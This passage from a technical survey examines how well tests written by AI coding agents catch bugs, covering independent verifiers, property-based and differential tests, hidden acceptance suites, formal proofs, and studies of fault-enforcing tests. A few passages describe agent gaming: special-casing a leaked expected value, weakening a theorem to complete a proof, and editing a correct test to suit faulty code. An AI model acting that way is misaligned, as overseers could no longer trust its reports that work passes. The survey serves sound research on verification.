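The verifier should also work in its own conversation, and its objective should not depend on the builder's success. The loop that runs the builder should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. Sion and April adapted these requirements from a standard for critical software.

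They tried part of this design on the three small services described earlier. They planted 46 faults, one at a time, in correct versions of the services and counted how many each set of tests detected:

| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| A verifier that saw only the specification | 90.6% |
| A verifier that saw the specification and the code | 93.7% |
| A verifier that saw the specification first and the code later | 95.4% |
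| The same procedure with another company's model | 85.1% |

In every row but the last, the builder and verifier were the same model, so a new conversation and a separate task were enough to gain up to 10 points. But for 34 of the 46 faults, the builder's tests did as well as the best verifier's. The verifier that saw the code from the start did better than the one that never saw it. That result might not hold for faulty code, because every program in the study was correct, so reading it could not mislead the verifier. The other company's model did no better than the builder, but the study included only one such model, and it may have been worse at writing tests.

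Independent tests can also be wrong. Only 0.7% of the best verifier's tests rejected correct behaviour, but if every test must pass, a single bad one can block a release. That rule would have blocked correct programs in 8 of the 15 runs. The count was 14 at first, because the software that ran the tests could not handle one common kind of test and recorded it as a failure on every program. Sion and April learned of the defect when a builder rejected the resulting counterexamples.

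### Rules checked on many inputs

Instead of an expected result for each input, a person can supply a rule that every result must obey. A property-based test checks such a rule on many generated inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define the goal roughly as follows, where f is the program, pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P is the rule:

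```
for every input x:  if pre(x), then P(x, f(x))
```

One common rule is that decoding an encoded file returns the original, which a tester can check without knowing what the encoded file should look like. The test needs a generator of valid inputs, because a failure on an invalid input is usually a false alarm. Hypothesis, a Python library, generates 100 inputs by default and reduces any failing input to a smaller one that still fails.

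The main danger is a rule that is true but too weak. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a sorting function returns its list in order. A function that drops elements can still pass. An encoder and decoder that both return their input unchanged will also pass every round-trip test.

Here are two rules for the shipping function:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

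totals = st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=999)

@given(totals)
def test_charge_is_0_or_5(total):
    assert shipping(total) in (0, 5)

@given(totals)
def test_free_exactly_from_50(total):
    assert (shipping(total) == 0) == (total >= 50)
```

The faulty function passes `test_charge_is_0_or_5` on every possible order, so more inputs won't expose the fault. It fails `test_free_exactly_from_50` only if the generator draws an order of exactly 50. If all 1,000 totals were equally likely, 100 draws would include a 50 about one time in ten, and 5,000 draws more than 99% of the time. Hypothesis does not draw evenly, so its chances differ, but a tester who knows the policy can avoid missing 50 by generating orders close to it.

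The rule that exposes the fault contains the comparison that the agent may have misunderstood. An agent that read "from 50" as "above 50" would write `total > 50` in the test too, and the faulty function would pass. For a function this short, a complete rule is almost a second copy of the code. Rules are more useful when a result is much easier to check than to produce, as with sorting.

### Comparing programs and comparing runs

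A differential test needs a second program, or a second way of running the same one, that should give the same answer. If the shop is replacing old software, it can run the old and new versions on thousands of past orders. If the old version charges 0 for an order of 50 and the new one charges 5, the comparison will expose the fault in the new one. But if the old version has `>` too, the two will agree and the test will miss the fault.

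The second program can also be a simpler one written for the purpose. Naziri and colleagues had a coding agent test cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs. The agent wrote a 92-line Python program that followed the scheduling rules in the manual, and compared its results with cronie's. For a job due every second day of the week from Sunday, cronie listed an extra time, midnight on Monday. The expected times came from the manual, but they depended on how the agent read it. If the same model writes both the program and the simpler version, the two may share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

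Metamorphic tests check a known relation between runs, so they don't need a second program. They suit software with no single right answer. A language model's reply can be worded in many ways, but it shouldn't change because the server running the model is handling other people's requests at the same time. The agent tested that relation on vLLM, a widely used language model server.

A relation can't catch a fault that affects both runs alike. If order totals are whole numbers, the faulty shipping function would be correct for a shop with a threshold of 51. Any relation that holds for every threshold, like the earlier one that a larger order never costs more to ship, will therefore pass on both the correct and the faulty version. To expose the fault, a relation has to use the threshold in the policy, for example by requiring orders of 50 and 51 to cost the same to ship.

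Naziri and colleagues tested ten established programs, including databases and compilers. Of the agent's tests, 78% checked a property stated in the documentation. In a random sample of 30 failures, only 9 were real faults, so someone still had to separate those from the agent's wrong expectations. The researchers filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated recent reports by other people, and maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest and rejected three. An agent can evidently get useful expected results from a manual that other people wrote, though software this well documented is a favourable case.

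### An acceptance suite fixed in advance

An organisation can also write the tests before the agent starts and deny it access to them. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while translating whole projects from one programming language to another. One agent writes the new code. Another runs the acceptance suite and reports how many tests passed and failed, with a diagnosis of what is missing or wrong. The agent that writes the code sees this report but not the tests. It also writes its own tests, which help to locate faults but count for little in deciding whether to accept the work. The system uses fixed rules to decide when the work is finished, so an agent can't end it by declaring the translation complete.

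The hardest of Habibi and colleagues' nine projects was a program of about 15,500 lines that manages optical modules in network switches. They wrote 105 tests that run the whole program and observe it from outside, so the same tests work on the Python original and the Rust translation. CodeMeepo's translation passed all 105. ReCodeAgent, a rival system that runs on the same model and checks its work mainly against tests it translates or writes itself, passed 53. Over all nine projects, CodeMeepo passed 1,334 of 1,348 tests and ReCodeAgent passed 1,129.

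These results fit the case for outside tests, but they can't show how much those tests contributed, because CodeMeepo also divides the work into stages and reruns earlier stages' tests as it goes, which ReCodeAgent does not. The final scores come from the same suite CodeMeepo used for feedback, so they don't show how it would do on tests it had never been run against.

Hiding the tests is only partly effective, because the report can include text from a failed assertion, and with it the expected value. An agent told that an order of 50 should cost 0 could add a special case for that order without correcting the rule. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this leak and treat a full pass as evidence rather than proof that the two programs behave alike.

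The suite also can't detect the loss of behaviour it doesn't test. After the stage that ran all 105 tests, another agent compared the original program with the translation part by part. It found four missing behaviours that no test covered, including the program's command-line options. New software has no original to compare against, so someone would need a list of everything the program should do.

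### Proof for every input

Even thousands of tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs, while a formal proof can cover all of them. The proof's author states a property in a precise mathematical language, writes a proof that the program has it, and runs a proof checker, which accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if the model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

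The largest example so far is a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the small test programs that pass those inputs to the libraries. They address whether each program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

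The guarantee covers inputs under 64 MB and holds within a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. It applies to the chosen test programs, not to every way of using a library. Within those bounds, it is much stronger than any number of test runs could provide. As the title of Smith's (2026) *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* indicates, the proofs are too long for anyone to read, but nobody has to, because a checker can verify them. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

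Other groups are extending the approach. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announces a proof about the complete run of a Linux program on x86 processors. These are harder to model than RISC-V processors but much more widely used. Like Anthropic's proofs, this one is about the compiled program, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

None of the properties in Anthropic's project would expose the fault in the shipping function, because both versions run without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls faults like this logic bugs, in which the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, but rarely in a way that automated tools detect. Someone has to state that rule before a proof can catch the bug.

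Both rules in the Hypothesis tests can be stated as theorems. A checker will accept a proof that the faulty function always charges 0 or 5, because it does. No valid proof exists that it makes shipping free exactly when the total is at least 50, because an order of 50 is a counterexample. If the theorem is written with "above 50" instead, a valid proof exists for the faulty function and not for the correct one, and a customer with an order of 50 still pays 5 for shipping.

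Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof checker can't determine whether the mathematical model matches the program or whether the stated property is what people wanted. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have no reason to play down its value.

Working from compiled code largely settles whether the formal model describes the actual program. A language model that rewrites a program in a formal language may describe a different one. Tolmach and Klaus recount a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a distributed database, keeps its copies consistent. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

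Their example of a wrong property starts from the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. A model that translated the statement into formal language declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never met and the false statement becomes provable.

### When the agent also writes the specification

All of these methods become less independent if the agent writes the rule, the reference program or the theorem. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) cites an earlier study by Vikram and colleagues, who found that properties written by language models were often untrue or trivial, such as checking only the type of the result. More recent results are better but still mixed. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled,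 but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, on specifications for programs, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement.

Writing a formal specification can be worthwhile even if nobody outside the agent checks it, because it makes the model reason explicitly about what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus mention that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude to formalise one of Anthropic's software packages and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but they don't think the exercise showed that the rest of the code was correct.

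Theorem's *lf-lean* presents a way to keep the human effort constant however much code the agents write. A person defines once how to produce the specification for each task, and the agents then have to prove that their work meets it. Theorem applied this to translation from one proof language to another, where the original text fixes what each translation must mean. New software is harder still, because there is no earlier behaviour to preserve. If the shop adds free shipping for members, someone has to decide whether members also get free shipping on gift cards, because testing and proof can't settle that.

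Sion and April propose letting an agent draft the list of what the tests must demonstrate and requiring a person to approve it. The list grows with the number of requirements, not the amount of code, so a person can still read it when the code is too long to review. This seems a reasonable use of limited human attention, but they haven't tested it. Their verifiers worked directly from finished specifications, and nobody drafted or approved such a list.

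Their study does suggest that a verifier can help people notice what a specification leaves open. Verifiers that started from the specification alone raised at least one question about it in 91% of runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one service. Verifiers that ran on the builder's model and started from the specification alone raised two of these points in most runs. The builder raised neither, and nor did the verifier that had the code from the start or the other company's model. No verifier asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which Sion and April had given as an example of an open question. For the shipping function, the useful question would be whether "from 50" includes an order of exactly 50, and the shop could answer it in one word.

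## Whether coverage and mutation scores show that tests find bugs

The loops described earlier are designed to raise coverage or a mutation score, so their value depends on whether suites with higher scores find more real bugs. Researchers study this by scoring many test suites, checking which faults each suite detects, and calculating the correlation between scores and fault detection. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together, and 0 means they are unrelated. By a common convention, a correlation below 0.4 is weak, 0.4 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.7 is strong.

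### Tests written by people

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs. They drew 31,000 suites at random from the developers' own tests, with sizes from 3 tests to 3,000, and used mutants in place of real faults. Their correlation measure, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of suites:

```
τ = (pairs that both measures rank the same way
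     − pairs that they rank in opposite ways) / all pairs
```

A τ of 0.8 means that the suite with higher coverage also kills more mutants in nine pairs out of ten. Across the five programs, τ between line coverage and the share of mutants killed ranged from 0.81 to 0.95.

But a larger suite usually runs more code and kills more mutants because it has more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed always fell. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it dropped from about 0.85 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a poor target, and suggested that the mutation score might be a better one.

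Both of them also worked on *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014), which tested the mutation score against real bugs. The researchers collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java projects, along with the tests that exposed them. They compared each developer suite with and without the test that exposed the bug. Adding that test raised the mutation score in 75% of 480 cases but line coverage in only 46%. The mutation score still rose in 59% of the 258 cases where line coverage stayed the same.

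For 73% of the bugs, a test that exposed the bug also killed at least one extra mutant. Changes to comparison operators, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, were among the mutants most often linked to real bugs in this way. For the other 95 bugs, the exposing tests killed no extra mutants. Just and colleagues thought that stronger or additional mutation operators could imitate 32 of these, including one where a programmer searched a name for its first dot instead of its last. They saw no obvious mutation operator for the remaining 63.

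Papadakis, Shin and colleagues then applied the fixed-size comparison to 231 real faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). When suite size varied, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. With size held constant, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

Papadakis and colleagues still recommended mutants as a guide for improving tests. Among suites of equal size, the 10% with the highest mutation scores found faults more often than randomly chosen suites. The average improvement was 11% for the Java faults and 46% for the C faults, counting only faults with a statistically significant difference. Most faults had at least one mutant that behaved very similarly, but such mutants made up less than 1% of the total, and the rest add noise to the score. This may help explain why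 KITE's bugs, which were modelled on past bugs, were a better guide than MUTGEN's standard mutants.

### The trouble with holding size constant

The 2014 and 2018 results on mutation seem to contradict each other. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) traced much of the conflict to the fixed-size method. Their team included Just as well as Holmes, whose coverage study had used that method.

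One problem is statistical. A suite either detects a particular fault or doesn't, and if nearly every suite detects it, the mutation score has almost no variation to explain. Suppose a pool of N tests contains K that reveal the fault, and a researcher draws n tests at random. The chance p of drawing at least one revealing test, and the highest correlation r that the mutation score can then reach, are:

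```
p     = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)
r_max = exp(−z² / 2) / √(2π × p × (1 − p))
```

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n tests from N, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The second formula assumes that mutation scores follow a normal distribution.

Even when half of the random test suites detect the fault (p = 0.5), the correlation between mutation score and detection can't exceed about 0.8. For one bug in the Closure compiler, 23 of 6,068 tests reveal the fault. A random tenth of the tests includes at least one of them 91% of the time, which limits the correlation to about 0.56. With a random fifth, the chance rises above 99% and the limit falls to about 0.2. A researcher could therefore find a weak correlation even if the mutation score predicted detection as well as possible. For most of the Java faults in the 2018 study, p was below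 0.1 or above 0.9 at more than half of the suite sizes.

The other problem is that nobody writes tests by drawing a set number at random. Chen and colleagues instead simulated something closer to a feedback loop, using the same 231 Java faults and the developers' tests. They went through the tests in random order and kept a test only if it added coverage or, in a separate run, killed a mutant that the tests already kept had missed. For the same number of tests, both methods found more faults than random choice. Until coverage was complete, choosing by coverage worked at least as well as choosing by mutants. After that, switching to mutants worked better than starting again with coverage or adding tests at random.

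This supports using coverage feedback first and mutation feedback afterwards, at least for choosing which behaviour to test. Developers who knew what the code should do wrote the expected results in these tests, so the simulation can't show what happens when a tool takes expected results from the code itself.

### Tests written by language models

Zhao and colleagues repeated the 2014 coverage study and the 2018 mutation study with tests written by 11 language models from 2025. Two models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 13 settings. The models wrote tests for 318 Java methods from Defects4J, each with a faulty and a fixed version. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), which selects its methods in the same way, counts 233 separate bugs among them.

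Each model received a method's code with some surrounding code and wrote one test suite for the faulty version and another for the fixed version. This produced 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting the bug if it contained at least one fault-revealing test.

For suites written from the fixed code, Zhao and colleagues averaged each model's scores and compared them with the share of bugs its tests detected. They then repeated the comparison with a fixed number of tests per method:

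| Measure | All tests | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mutation score | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The correlations for line coverage with 3 and 5 tests are not statistically significant. The others largely remained when suite size was fixed, unlike in the earlier studies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because each suite covers a single method, so its size reflects how much there is to test. The earlier studies drew tests from a whole project, where every extra test tends to reach new code.

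These figures make branch coverage and the mutation score reasonable ways to compare how well models write regression tests. They are less helpful for deciding whether one model should keep working on its tests. A more capable model may both achieve higher coverage and write better assertions. Coverage and the number of bugs found would then rise together across models, even if extra coverage found no extra bugs.

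For each model, Zhao and colleagues also repeatedly picked 100 of the methods at random and correlated the average score of the model's tests with the share of bugs detected. The correlations were weak for every model, and typically below 0.2 for coverage. This comparison doesn't settle the question for a loop either, because the samples differ in which methods they contain. A short method may be easy to cover fully and still contain a bug that is hard to expose. Measuring the effect of a loop would require counting the bugs its tests detect on the same methods after each round.

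For suites written from the faulty code, coverage correlated weakly with bug detection, both across models and within them. In one example, a method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if Java stores them as different types. The faulty version returned false for "abc" stored in two different types. A model given this version wrote a test asserting that the two were not equal, but when given the fixed version, it asserted that they were equal. Both tests make the same call and differ only in the expected result, which coverage does not measure.

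Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for the faulty code, because mutation testing needs a passing suite. They also reviewed 16 earlier evaluations of models as test writers and found that only one included faulty code, so most published scores measure how well model-written tests protect code that already works.

### Inputs and paths that tests leave out

Even for correct code, a single score doesn't show which behaviour the tests neglect. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, introduce a set of measures called BlindSpotEval to find out. They applied it to ObligBench, their collection of 895 complex and 700 simpler Java functions from public code. In the main experiment, four models wrote tests for the complex functions under four prompting strategies, which gave 14,320 generated tests, each a file for one function. About 72% of the files ran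 successfully and went on to be scored by three measures:

- Boundary-value adequacy is the share of relevant special inputs that the tests use. These include null (no value at all), empty text or lists, zero, negative numbers, and values just around a constant in the code.
- Control-flow adequacy measures whether the tests notice when a decision always goes one way, or when the code for a particular case disappears.
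- Oracle strength measures whether an assertion fails when the function returns a different value or raises a different type of error. A crash doesn't count.

The shipping function shows how these scores can differ. Its tests, with orders of 30 and 80, get full marks for control flow and oracle strength because they fail if the comparison is always true or always false, or if either return value changes. But they use only two of the five special inputs, one below 50 and one above, so their boundary score is 40%. Adding an order of exactly 50 would raise it to 60%. The other two special inputs are zero and a negative total.

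Some of the average scores on the complex functions were:

| Measure | What the tests should check | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary values | True as an input | 0.931 |
| | Empty text or lists | 0.388 |
| | Null | 0.348 |
| | Negative numbers | 0.238 |
| Control flow | `if` conditions | 0.448 |
| | Fallback cases, for values that no listed case matches | 0.312 |
| | Exception handlers, which run after an error | 0.100 |
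| Oracle strength | Returned values | 0.842 |
| | Type of error raised | 0.625 |

The tests used null in only 34.8% of the places where the function could receive it, and negative numbers in 23.8%. They mostly covered ordinary inputs and the paths that run when nothing goes wrong, a pattern researchers have also seen in tests written by people. When two of the models also wrote tests for the simpler functions, negative and empty inputs were again among the least covered.

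The boundary scores probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Shi and colleagues derive many of the special inputs from a parameter's type, so they expect a test with a negative value for every whole-number parameter, even an order total that can never be negative. Their analysis also couldn't determine the value of 29% of the inputs in the tests, and those inputs can't raise the score.

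The low score for exception handlers is harder to dismiss. When Shi and colleagues emptied a handler, the tests detected the change only about one time in ten. An ordinary mutation score largely hides this gap because PITest, with the settings they used, made mutants for fewer than half of the exception handlers and for only 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error.

### Whether feedback closes the gaps

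The four prompting strategies allow a comparison of feedback with plain prompting, in which the model sees only the function and basic instructions. In the planning strategy, the model first lists the behaviour, inputs, branches and errors to test. Mutation feedback adds one round to planning, in which the model sees the surviving mutants and improves its tests. For coverage feedback, Shi and colleagues used Panta, the loop based on missed paths. The results for GPT-5.4, which had the fewest failed test files, were:

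| What the tests should check | Plain prompt | Planning | Planning and mutation feedback | Coverage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null inputs | 33% | 66% | 69% | 26% |
| Empty inputs | 49% | 40% | 55% | 32% |
| Zero | 56% | 76% | 81% | 50% |
| Exactly at a boundary in the code | 50% | 95% | 100% | 42% |
| `if` conditions | 72% | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Fallback cases | 36% | 34% | 35% | 43% |
| Statements that raise an error | 62% | 49% | 56% | 65% |

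Mutation feedback did better than plain prompting on all four kinds of input, but most of the gain on three of them came from planning alone. Feedback made a larger difference on negative inputs, where the score rose from 43% with planning to 62%. For control flow, mutation feedback did not improve on plain prompting. It did with Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model, which scored 22% on `if` conditions with a plain prompt, 58% with planning and 60% with mutation feedback.

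Tests refined with coverage feedback used fewer special inputs than tests from plain prompting, but did slightly better on fallback cases and on statements that raise an error. They probably used fewer special inputs because an input like null adds no coverage if empty text already runs the same branch. The coverage loop discarded the order of 50 for the same reason.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to coverage feedback because Panta had only one repair attempt per function. In 1,073 of its 3,580 runs, it produced a placeholder with no real test. The scores also leave out files that failed to run. Failures were more common with plain prompting (33%) than with mutation feedback (27%) or planning (21%), so the strategies' scores cover somewhat different sets of functions.

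BlindSpotEval also treats the existing code as correct. Of the files it excluded, 623 contained an assertion that contradicted the function. Shi and colleagues count these as wrong expected results, but the functions come from public projects, so some of the assertions may have been right. On the faulty shipping function, adding a test that expects a charge of 5 for an order of 50 raises the boundary score from 40% to 60%. If the test expects 0 instead, it fails, and BlindSpotEval excludes the whole file.

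## Whether tests written from faulty code protect the fault

A model that bases a test on the faulty shipping function will write one that expects 5 for an order of 50, which protects the fault. Two studies from 2026 measured how often this happens. One used real bugs in Java methods and kept every test the models wrote. The other planted faults in changes to large Python projects and refined the tests in a feedback loop.

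### Faulty and fixed versions of one method

For *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen reused the 318 methods and 11 models from their study of coverage and mutation scores. Each model again wrote tests from the faulty and the fixed version of every method, and the researchers ran all the tests on both versions. They call fault-revealing tests "effective" and fault-enforcing tests "misguided". Each model wrote about 3,500 tests from each version, with these average results:

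| Code the model saw | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Even when given the fixed code, a model occasionally writes a wrong expected result that happens to match the bug. When given the faulty code, models did this eight times as often, and they wrote tests that exposed the bug about a third as often. The difference comes from the code in the prompt, not the acceptance rule described earlier, because this experiment didn't discard failing tests.

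Models that wrote more fault-revealing tests from the fixed code also wrote more fault-enforcing tests from the faulty code. The correlation between the two counts was 0.90. Some models write more tests overall, which inflates that figure, but the correlation between the shares of such tests was still 0.72. A likely reason is that both results depend on following code closely. A model that works out exactly what a method returns will write correct expectations for correct code and wrong ones for faulty code. Models that reasoned step by step before answering fit this pattern, as 4.6% of their tests from faulty code were fault-enforcing, compared with 2.9% for models that answered directly.

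### How likely a model finds each test

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen used these probabilities to check whether a bug in the prompt shifts a model towards tests that protect it. For a test T of n tokens and a prompt containing the code C, they calculated the average log probability per token:

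```
S(T, C) = (1/n) × Σ log P(token i | C, tokens 1 to i−1)
```

A score closer to zero means that the model was more likely to write that test. Three open models scored tests that other developers' models had written, so that no model could favour its own style:

| Scoring model | Enforcing tests, given faulty code | Enforcing tests, given fixed code | Revealing tests, given faulty code | Revealing tests, given fixed code |
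|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.21 | −1.31 | −1.30 | −1.23 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | −1.59 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.29 | −2.43 | −2.50 | −2.42 |

With all three models, the faulty code made fault-enforcing tests more likely and fault-revealing tests less likely. The differences per token are small, but they compound over a whole test. With natural logarithms, a difference of 0.10 per token makes a 100-token test about 22,000 times as likely.

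### Feedback rounds on faulty code

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen then added a feedback loop. When a test failed to execute, they sent the error message back to the model and had it revise its tests. After three rounds with the faulty code in the prompt, more of the tests ran. Each model had on average 18 more fault-revealing tests, which expose a bug, and 32 more fault-enforcing tests, which protect one.

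### Replacing the code with a description

Their remedy is to hide the faulty code from the model when it writes the tests. The model first reads the method and writes a short description of what it is meant to do, with an instruction not to quote the code because it might contain a bug. It then writes the tests from a new prompt that includes the description instead of the method's code.

In a stronger version, the model looks for mistakes before it writes the description. It checks whether the logic does what the method's name and context suggest, and whether the method lacks safeguards such as checks for missing values. It then describes a corrected method. The table compares both versions with several alternatives, all starting from faulty code. The last two columns each cover one kind of test and show how many of the 318 methods had at least one test of that kind.

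| What the test-writing prompt contained | Enforcing tests | Revealing tests | Methods with an enforcing test | Methods with a revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 62 | 45 |
| Faulty code and the description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 61 | 52 |
| Faulty code and an instruction to look for mistakes | 3.85% | 3.06% | 66 | 54 |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% | 29 | 55 |
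| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 48 | 73 |
| Description written after looking for mistakes | 1.91% | 4.98% | 42 | 87 |

Showing the model the description beside the code barely helped, and telling it to look for mistakes while the code stayed in view barely helped either. When the description and the code disagree, the model seems to follow the code.

Models given neither the code nor a description exposed bugs in more methods than models given the faulty code. They had only the class around the method, so many of the expected results in their tests were guesses. Only 57% of their tests passed on either version of the code, compared with 81% of tests written from a description.

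The description also made the feedback loop more useful. Over three rounds, the loop added 36 fault-revealing tests and 18 fault-enforcing ones, about the reverse of its result with faulty code.

Because the model writes the description from faulty code, the description can repeat the bug. One buggy method inserted a tooltip into a web page without first converting special characters. The basic description left that step out, and the model wrote three tests that protected the bug and none that exposed it. The stronger description included the step and led to five tests that exposed the bug.

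Two people read all 636 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus wrote with the stronger version. Gemini's descriptions repeated the bug for 15% of methods and gave the correct behaviour for 62%. For Qwen the figures were 21% and 47%. The remaining descriptions did neither. Tests written from those descriptions seldom enforced the bug, but they seldom exposed it either. Even when Gemini described the correct behaviour, its tests exposed the bug in only 80 of 198 methods.

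The remedy requires one extra request to the model and does little harm when the code is correct. The share of tests that failed on correct code rose from 37% to 39%, while line coverage rose from 71% to 75%.

It works best when general knowledge shows what the code should do. That knowledge includes the need to convert special characters in web pages, but not a particular shop's shipping policy. Given the faulty shipping function, a model would probably write "free shipping on orders above 50", and the resulting test would expect a charge of 5 for an order of 50. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen acknowledge that models may guess wrongly about private or specialised software.

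### Tests for a model's own code

A coding agent usually has the user's request, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the purpose from the code. Konstantinou and colleagues also tested whether having the request is enough to keep faulty code from weakening the tests. Five models wrote tests for faulty, model-written solutions to short programming tasks. Adding the faulty code to the task description lowered the share of faults detected by 13 percentage points on average. The share was only 2 points higher for tests written from both the description and the code than for tests written from the code alone.

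This result helps to explain why Zhao, Zhou and Cohen's descriptions made so little difference when given alongside the code. Their descriptions could contain the bug, but the models here relied mainly on the code even though the description was the original task. Asking the models to reason step by step or to question their own tests did not close the gap. The number of tests and their coverage did not explain the gap either, since most suites ran well over 90% of lines whatever the prompt contained.

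Older work suggests that faulty code also affects a model that only reviews tests. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed models an assertion and asked whether it was correct. GPT-4o mini accepted correct assertions 60% of the time when it saw the correct code and its class, and 47% when the code contained a planted fault. DeepSeek V3's figures were 55% and 39%. An agent faces a similar decision when a correct test fails on its faulty code, and seeing that code may lead it to change the test.

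*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models were less easily misled by faulty code they had generated themselves than by other faulty code. But the models tested are now several generations old, and the later experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues shows that faulty code placed earlier in the same conversation still weakens the tests.

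Removing the code doesn't guarantee good tests either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, wrote test suites from a specification alone. Only 30% to 56% of the suites passed on a correct program written by people. A single wrong test fails a whole suite, so the share of wrong tests may be much lower than the share of failed suites. Still, an agent that trusted such a suite would often change correct code.

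### Programs that a model may recognise

A model's tests sometimes fit the intended program better than they fit the code in the prompt. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) started with public programs for which a model had already written a fully passing test suite. They made a small change to each program's behaviour, usually on one line, and asked the model for new tests in a fresh session.

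One program counts the distinct strings in its input. A changed version ignores the last string, so it returns 9 when given ten different strings. GPT-5.2 saw only the changed version but wrote a test that expected the correct answer, 10. Across eight models, 23,977 of 119,163 tests failed on the changed code, and 99% of those passed on the original.

Haroon and colleagues count these failures as a weakness because they treat each change as a new requirement. If the change were a bug, the same tests would reveal it. The researchers suggest that the models were trained on similar programs and so wrote tests for the usual behaviour. A model could also produce these failures by missing a small change in the code, so the failures don't prove that it had memorised the program. The study doesn't report how many of the passing tests would have failed on the original, so it gives no rate of fault-enforcing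 tests.

Familiarity may also explain some of the success of Zhao, Zhou and Cohen's remedy. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote 88 fault-revealing tests from the faulty code, 359 from its stronger descriptions and 361 from the fixed code. The methods they tested come from well-known open-source libraries, whose corrected versions have been public for years. The researchers doubt that the models were recalling memorised tests, because replacing the code with a paraphrase improved the results. But a model could also remember how a method should behave and put that into its description.

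### Planted faults in 145 pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change that developers review before merging it into a project's main code. Charoosaei and colleagues simulated a developer who submits a faulty pull request, has a model write tests for it, and merges both without checking the tests. They used 145 past pull requests from the Python projects SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis).

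They built the experiment in several steps:

- They made 60,780 mutants of the code around each change and discarded any that the project's own tests detected. A developer could have merged the rest without noticing.
- For each remaining mutant, a model saw the correct and faulty versions and had up to eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. The researchers kept only mutants for which it succeeded, which removed equivalent ones.
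- Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each fault. It saw the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between them, but never the correct version.
- A loop ran the test and returned the result, for up to six turns, until the test passed on the faulty code and covered the changed lines.

If a test still failed after six turns, Charoosaei and colleagues kept the last attempt that covered the changed lines, so their results include some fault-revealing tests that the usual acceptance rule would remove:

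| Type of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
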